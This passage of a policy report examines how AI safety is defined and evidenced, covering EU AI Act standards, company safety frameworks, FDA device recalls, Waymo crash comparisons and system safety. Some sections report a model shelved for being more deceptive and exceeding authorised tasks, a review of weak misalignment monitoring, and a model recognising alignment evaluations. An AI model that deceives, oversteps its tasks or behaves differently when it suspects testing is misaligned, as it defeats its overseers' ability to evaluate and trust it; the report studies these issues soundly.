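5. The company monitors the software in use, and repeats the assessment if it makes a substantial modification.

Nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the software goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a guide to this part of the Act, confirms that providers assess themselves for every use in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to inspect products.

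The triage tool falls under Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage, but it is also a medical device. For such overlaps, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider to follow the procedure in the product law. For most diagnostic software, that procedure involves a notified body, so an outside organisation would probably inspect the triage tool, while the maker of the recruitment software would assess its own product. The Commission can extend outside inspection to more uses, but it first has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

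### The presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives an engineer little to test against. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. The European Commission requests them from European standards organisations and cites the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat it as meeting the matching legal requirements. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers (*Article 40*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

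An authority can still overturn the presumption. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof in favour of the company that followed the standard. This helps the company in a dispute but doesn't show how often the software harms anyone.

Standards also set, in practice, how much risk is acceptable, though elected lawmakers do not write them. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described standard-setting as a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". Its officials observe the AI committee's meetings but do not draft the text or vote. They can refuse to cite a finished standard that falls short of the law, but they cannot interfere with technical content that complies with the law.

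Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that made the complaint, argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It had asked for the affiliations of the experts on the committee, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The Commission points to other safeguards. The standards bodies must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation. These safeguards may catch a bad standard, but outsiders will still find it hard to learn who was on the committee, let alone whose idea of acceptable risk shaped the standard.

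The standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still under development that month.

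EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the two bodies that wrote the standard, describes a framework for governance, documentation and consistency over a system's life. A company could follow this framework, keep excellent records and still consistently produce inaccurate software. Hauer's complaint about road standards also applies here, since nobody yet knows how much harm a given clause prevents.

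The EU postponed the high-risk requirements because standards were missing and many countries had not yet set up the authorities they needed. Most of the requirements would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
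| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, without the high-risk requirements |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices |

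No provider has yet had to complete the Act's assessment for a high-risk system, so nobody can compare systems that passed with those that did not, and any claim that the procedure reduces harm is still a prediction.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but the European Parliament notes that following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

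### What the AI Act calls safety

The Act's opening article (European Commission, *Article 1*) provides for a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights", and includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among those rights. Safety is therefore one of several aims, and much of what this report calls social and environmental safety appears in the Act as rights.

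Recruitment software can be high-risk under the AI Act because it may discriminate, even though it is unlikely to injure anyone. A company that calls its recruitment software "safe under the AI Act" is using the word "safe" more broadly than the Act does.

In 2026 the EU narrowed its use of the word "safety" further. Under the amended definition, a part of a product has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger qualifies, but AI that shortens the wait for the lift does not, unless its failure would endanger someone. The EU said the older wording risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason.

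The EU AI Act lists environmental protection among its purposes but has fewer rules for it than for its other aims. Providers of general-purpose models must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but the Act sets no limit, so a model can comply however much energy it uses.

### Rulebooks that disagree

American policy documents differ even more about what safety is. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a bill then before California's governor. The Blueprint, whose first principle is that systems should be safe and effective, addresses unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and recommends independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047 dealt with powerful models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, for instance if someone planning an attack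 used them.

Wang concludes that a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other. A lender's model that unfairly rejected Black applicants would violate the Blueprint but would not have violated SB 1047. Conversely, a chatbot might treat all its users fairly and pass an audit of its ordinary use, yet give a skilled attacker real help with a biological weapon.

Even if the Blueprint and SB 1047 agree about what safety is and merely deal with different dangers, as a fire code and a food hygiene code do, both used the word "safe" without qualification. A company that satisfied one of them could have advertised its model as safe without mentioning the other, whereas a restaurant inspector does not declare the whole building safe.

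Neither document became a binding rule, because the Blueprint was voluntary and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a few weeks after Wang's article appeared. He objected in his veto message that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is close to the Blueprint's position on where the danger lies.

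A year later, California passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to hire outside auditors. A developer complies largely by following a framework it wrote itself, so two developers with very different frameworks could both comply.

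Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on its exact definition. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the same few words to cover civil rights, job losses, biosecurity and foreign access to computing power. Such vagueness helps build coalitions, but it also lets the meaning change when a new government takes office. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

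Two government institutes then changed their names. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes the change as a turn towards national security and crime. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new priorities changed which harms the governments' own testers would look for, and so what a good result from them would mean, though the new names made no AI system more or less dangerous.

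### How AI companies write about safety

Where the law leaves the details to developers, the developers' own documents set the rules. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present safety to the public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. About half were blog-style updates on policies, committees and similar measures. Most of the rest were opinion pieces, and a few were help pages or research documents.

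The team used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some arrangements seem natural and gives authority to particular people. Two researchers developed a set of labels, such as "developer responsibility" and "metaphors", and tested it on samples from each company. One of them then applied the labels to every document. The team compared the results across companies and looked for what the texts left out.

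The documents divide responsibility among companies, which promise to test their models; users, who are supposed to follow usage policies and report problems; and governments, which are supposed to provide guidance. De and colleagues found much less about accountability, by which they mean who must answer for harm after it happens. The companies welcomed some regulation as long as it was light. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google warned that badly designed liability rules might reduce safety.

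The companies also describe safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and presented gradual release as a way to learn the rest, which means that the public takes part in the test. This view is reasonable for a technology whose uses nobody can fully predict, but it makes normative safety hard to assess because a promise to keep learning gives inspectors no fixed limit to check a system against.

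Comparisons with other industries are common in the documents. Anthropic, for example, compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. The comparison supports the case for testing, but it leaves out that the operator of a nuclear plant does not decide for itself how much radiation is acceptable.

The study is an interpretation of what companies publish, so it cannot show how well they test their models. The search may also have shaped the findings. "Responsibility" and "accountability" were among the seven search words, so passages about responsibility were to be expected. The scarcity of passages about who is accountable for harm is more informative, because a search for "accountability" should have found them if they were common.

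### Cleared devices and missing trials

Medical devices are a better test of the value of certification, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been clearing AI devices for years. It clears most of them through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial. The FDA can therefore clear a new device based on its equivalence to an older one, even if nobody tested either of them on patients.

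*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for clinical evidence behind 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which patients get the device. Some makers may have given the FDA results that they never published, so a hospital reading the public record could not tell whether those 226 devices had been tested.

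*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) tracked 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had not been clinically validated.

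These figures show that FDA clearance is weak evidence about safety in use. They do not show that cleared AI devices are dangerous, since about 94% of them had no recall, a recall may involve only a software update, and a count of recalls does not adjust for exposure. The recalls also came from the regulatory system itself, which requires makers to report and correct faults in devices already on the market. Problems missed at clearance were caught later under these rules.

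### The release that OpenAI stopped

Rules can also keep a system off the market. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

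This case shows that a rule can prompt a company to act before there are any injuries to record. The model had not yet reached the public, so there was no public harm to count, but OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a test result. Its willingness to accept the delay suggests that company standards can get in the way of business.

The case also shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests, judged the result and enforced the decision. It could have chosen a lower standard, and the same model would have passed. The public learned that the model had failed, but can infer little from that about how dangerous it would have been or how much safer its successor is.

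### Satisfied to the letter

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for a model's dangerous abilities and specify safeguards for models that cross them. Singhal argues that a company can fully comply with its framework and still deploy an unsafe system. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety by the risk that society tolerates, but the developer sets the framework's thresholds. Safety also depends on the whole system, including the people who use it, and the framework mostly concerns the model. Singhal concludes that these frameworks provide security, by which he means that they enforce a boundary their owner has drawn.

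Suppose a company's safety framework covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and its chatbot passes every test by refusing to help with any of them. The same chatbot could encourage a user's delusions for weeks without crossing a threshold, because the framework has none for delusions. The company could truthfully say that the model met its safety framework, but the user's family would have good reason to consider that irrelevant.

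Singhal's move from "not proof of safety" to "really security" is less convincing. If security just means enforcing a boundary somebody drew, then a 12-foot lane is a security measure, and so is most safety engineering. The objection about who draws the boundary is stronger. It applies most to a framework that the developer writes and grades, and less to a law that a parliament has debated. Singhal also accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower the risk in practice. Compliance may therefore make a system safer without showing that it is safe enough.

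Certificates can also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional certification assumes the approved design stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. Many AI products run on another company's large model, which that company can update without telling the product's maker. If the triage tool worked this way, its rankings could change while the hospital's paperwork still described the old version. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but that only helps if someone notices the change. Lee and colleagues propose continually updating the safety case with results from tests and monitoring.

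Commercial pressure makes all of this worse. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It found that pressure to deploy new technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance, the work of verifying that a system does what its maker claims. It also warns that assurance tends to miss harm away from the place of use. A camera system that makes a factory safer may pass every test there even if badly paid workers in another country labelled the images used to train it. The literature search was limited to 20 days, and the review surveys concerns rather than measuring how often checks are skipped.

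### The case for rules

Despite the limits of rules, an inspector can apply them before a system has hurt anyone, whereas operating records and clinical trials take time and expose people to the system while they run. It would make no sense to wait for an operating record when a harm might happen once and kill thousands. In such a case, even a crude rule is better than none, as long as it has some connection with the danger.

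Rules can also hold competitors to the same requirements. Without them, a company that pays for careful testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. CEN-CENELEC says harmonised standards also give companies legal certainty, so they know in advance what the authorities will expect. However, a provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the new requirements apply can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Two identical recruitment tools could therefore face different duties if one went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

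Finally, rules are enforceable. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, a company that breaks them will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In California, a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody can fine a company for failing to be safe in general, because enforcement needs a stated duty and a way to prove that the company breached it.

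Some of the weaknesses above arise because the rules concern paperwork, as those on quality management do. Lawmakers could avoid these weaknesses by writing rules about results. The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent does this in part. It covers systems designed to make such images, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. To apply that test, an inspector has to find out how often the system still produces the images when people try to get around its safeguards, so a finding of compliance would also be evidence about harm.

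## Safety in practice: evidence from trials and operating records

Measuring how often a system still produces forbidden images is a test of substantive safety. Researchers use the same method for cars and hospital software. They count the harms, divide by exposure, compare the rate with a fair baseline and state how uncertain the comparison is. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is the best-documented case in AI because it publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

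### From a crash count to a comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 in all. That rate is 82% lower than the 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas, who would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance.

Some of the reduction could be due to chance. A fleet that averages 180 crashes over this distance could easily have had between about 155 and 210, which would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%.

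This range doesn't account for errors in the baseline, which may matter more. Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raised the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Some correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report every injury crash, but a national estimate may not fit Phoenix or San Francisco.

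Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police reports covered 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would seem to crash about 75% more often if compared with the first figure.

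*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to match harms with exposure. It gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents include near misses and software faults and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California. The paper includes a caution about the comparison.

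### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, and the deaths are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If a system's true error rate is r, the chance of a clean record over n cases is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At any rate above 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. A triage tool with a clean record over 300 patients could therefore still have an error rate of 1%.

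A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated the US rate at 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Its newest figure is 1.02, for the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). To show a rate below that, the fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death.

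Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall short of this requirement even if none of its crashes had killed anyone. One death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles, and two would raise it to about 617 million. The company accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers could easily fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none.

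The national death rate is also a poor baseline for a fleet that operates in only a few cities. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average overstates the risk in Boston about threefold and understates it in Memphis by about the same factor. To show that its death rate is no higher than the local one, a fleet would need nearly 900 million miles without a death in a city with a third of the national rate, but about 100 million in a city with three times the national rate.

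Researchers therefore study outcomes that are serious but more common, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Hauer's warning about substitutes applies to these measures too. A system could prevent thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people but barely changes the injury rate.

### Waymo and human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is Waymo's own research. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the baseline, they combined state crash and mileage data for 2023 with detailed traffic counts to compare Waymo's cars with people driving in the same places at the same times.

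The time of day matters because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Awan notes that Waymo's cars do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do. A group of human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

Against this adjusted baseline, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag was 86% lower (80% to 93%), and its rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury was 90% lower (78% to 100%). Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

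The adjustment is fair, but it affects what the result means, because the human drivers on the road at 2 a.m. include drunk and exhausted ones. They belong in the baseline if a city wants to compare robotaxis with its present traffic. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different baseline, and Waymo says there are no public data from which to build one. Restricting the comparison to drivers of the newest cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in the newest cars.

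An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin on its main measure. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

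| | Scanlon and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 127 million | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Period ends | September 2025 | 2024 | June 2026 |
| Human baseline | Same places, days and hours | Same areas and years | Same parts of each city |
| Police-reportable crashes | Not studied | 68% lower | Not a headline measure |
| Injury crashes | 82% lower | 81% lower | 82% lower |
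| Serious injury or death | 90% lower | Not a headline measure | 95% lower |

The three comparisons agree on injury crashes, which is reassuring, but they draw on many of the same crashes and all depend on mileage figures that Waymo supplies. Other companies don't publish their miles, so nobody can tell how often their cars crash, as IIHS pointed out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The favourable evidence therefore applies to Waymo and not to driverless cars in general.

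The results also vary by city. IIHS found that crash rates were 71% lower than human drivers' in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures may differ partly because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged property but injured nobody.

Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers is at intersections. Over 56.7 million miles, its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, according to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

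Rear-end crashes have fallen less, with those causing injuries down 48% in Waymo's latest figures. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers, which is evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars get hit more because they brake abruptly. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The overall reduction therefore seems to be smaller because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

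Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

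Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injury crashes per mile. Empty cars do make robotaxi crashes look milder than they would with passengers on board.

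Jang also compared the crash descriptions, which the operators write themselves, with the separate fields that record which part of each vehicle was hit. In 26 crashes these fields indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the descriptions identified just seven of them. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore get a version of events that favours the operator.

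None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). There is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. The evidence is much weaker for deaths and for roads that Waymo has only begun to use.

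### The stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School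 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a traffic rule while the company's crash record remained excellent. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents it covered did not add to the crash rate. The cars were still unsafe in this respect when judged by the traffic rules, regardless of their injury record.

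Most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if it had made each encounter with a bus less dangerous, because Waymo was driving so many more miles. It had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and it drove about 100 million more in the next six months. The incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, but we can't tell from them whether it helped.

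To find out, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed illegally. They would need the same figures for human drivers, who also pass stopped buses, for comparison. Miles driven are the wrong measure of exposure because very few involve a school bus. For the same reason, a long record without an injured child is weak evidence that the cars behave safely around buses. FHWA advises studying near misses where crashes are too rare to count, and that advice applies well here.

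### A randomised trial in breast screening

Much of the argument about Waymo is over which baseline to compare it with. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem because the people with and without the new system are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Few cleared medical devices have been tested this way, but AI-supported breast screening has.

The trial involved about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists used AI to help them read the mammograms in one group, while two radiologists read them without AI in the other. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other, and the AI-supported group had no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists'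 reading workload, the medical news service ecancer reported in January 2026.

Doctors diagnose some cancers between one screening and the next, either because the screening missed them or because they grew quickly. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, but the difference was not statistically significant and could have arisen by chance. The trial therefore does not show whether AI affects how often interval cancers occur.

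The interval result matters because finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery or drugs. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that the extra cancers found at screening were worth finding. Fewer deaths from breast cancer would be the best evidence, but would take many more years to establish.

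The trial is still unusually good evidence because it compared established practice with the way of working a clinic would adopt, radiologists included. It supports the claim that AI can take over part of the reading without missing more cancers, at least in a screening programme like Sweden's.

### When a good record does not carry over

An operating record describes a particular system in a particular setting, and a software update can change that system overnight. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a faulty release made its cars as dangerous as human drivers for 5 million miles, it would cause about 15 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to about 81%. Waymo says it tests each release before deployment and sets out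 the evidence in a safety case. Those tests, rather than the pooled crash record, are the main evidence about a newly deployed release.

New settings cause similar problems. Waymo's record contains little freeway driving and no appreciable snow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year.

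Operating records sometimes omit harm because nobody measures it. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that selected patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs. The United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still selected the wrong patients, so a record of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

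An AI system can also make its own failures harder to notice. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn about errors that look plausible and pass into routine work. If nurses come to rely on a triage tool and stop checking its rankings, they will report fewer mistakes whether or not it makes fewer, so a falling error count could be a sign of danger. The paper is a perspective and does not estimate how common such failures are, but it gives hospitals a good reason to check a random sample of rankings as well as waiting for complaints.

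### Catastrophes with no history

Operating records are least informative about catastrophes that have never happened. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. If AI has caused no catastrophe since then, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. Even this bound assumes that the models stayed the same, but they have become far more capable.

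For this kind of risk, evaluators have to rely on what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on evidence withheld from the public version.

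The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating, because a rating based on limited capability holds only until a more capable model arrives. One based on tested safeguards might last longer, but someone would still have to show that the safeguards worked on the new model.

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, where the model may have no such suspicion, although the result doesn't show that it would have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real. Crash records don't have this problem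 because they come from real driving.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The examples so far also differ in what researchers measured. The Swedish trial tested radiologists and software working together. Waymo's crash rate depends on the software, sensors, staff who advise the cars remotely, streets and other drivers. A model's test score may depend only on the model.

Many safety engineers think that only the first kind of measurement can be about safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, who argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A lift that often fails to move because of a faulty sensor is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt. People can get hurt even when every component works as specified.

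Suppose a hospital cuts the number of nurses who recheck waiting patients because the triage tool seems to make rechecking unnecessary. The tool correctly gives a patient a low priority on arrival, but the patient's condition then worsens in the waiting room and the patient dies. The software made no error, and the nurses followed their instructions. The danger came from how the hospital combined the software with the nurses' work, so testing the software more thoroughly would not have revealed it.

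Dobbe describes a Tesla that crashed in Florida in May 2016 while using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. The car did not brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to remain engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but found that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The car's vision system had not been designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. A better vision system might have prevented the crash, as might a system that kept the driver watching the road.

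Leveson's approach focuses on hazards, which are conditions that will lead to an accident in bad enough circumstances. A car moving past a school bus while children may be crossing is a hazard even if no child is there. On this view, Waymo and NHTSA should treat each such incident as a safety failure without waiting for a collision. This approach is a better guide to the school-bus problem than a crash rate, but a city cannot use it to determine whether robotaxis injure fewer people overall.

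Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for software that sorts cases into two groups. For a triage tool, it could be the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen patient who later deteriorates above one who does not. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score does not measure what happens to patients near the bottom of the list, or whether staff can overrule the ranking when the emergency department is full.

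Kroll and colleagues accept that responsible design requires good scores but deny that good scores establish safety. They say the same of benchmarks with "safety" in their names, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A chatbot might refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark of single questions and still comply with one during a long conversation, or do damage once a company gives it access to the company's files and email. Calling such a model "safe" because of its score makes a claim about uses that the benchmark didn't test.

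The whole-system view is hard to apply because a model's developer cannot study every hospital, school and company that will use the model. Component tests may be the only evidence available when someone has to decide whether to release it. METR's reasoning shows that such tests can sometimes support a conclusion about whole systems. If a model is incapable of a dangerous task, it cannot do that task as part of any larger system, as long as the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities and users cannot add the missing ones.

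Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how risk arises in real organisations. The history of industrial accidents supports their focus on organisations, but it does not show that a component's capabilities are unimportant, since the same careless company can do more damage with a more capable model.

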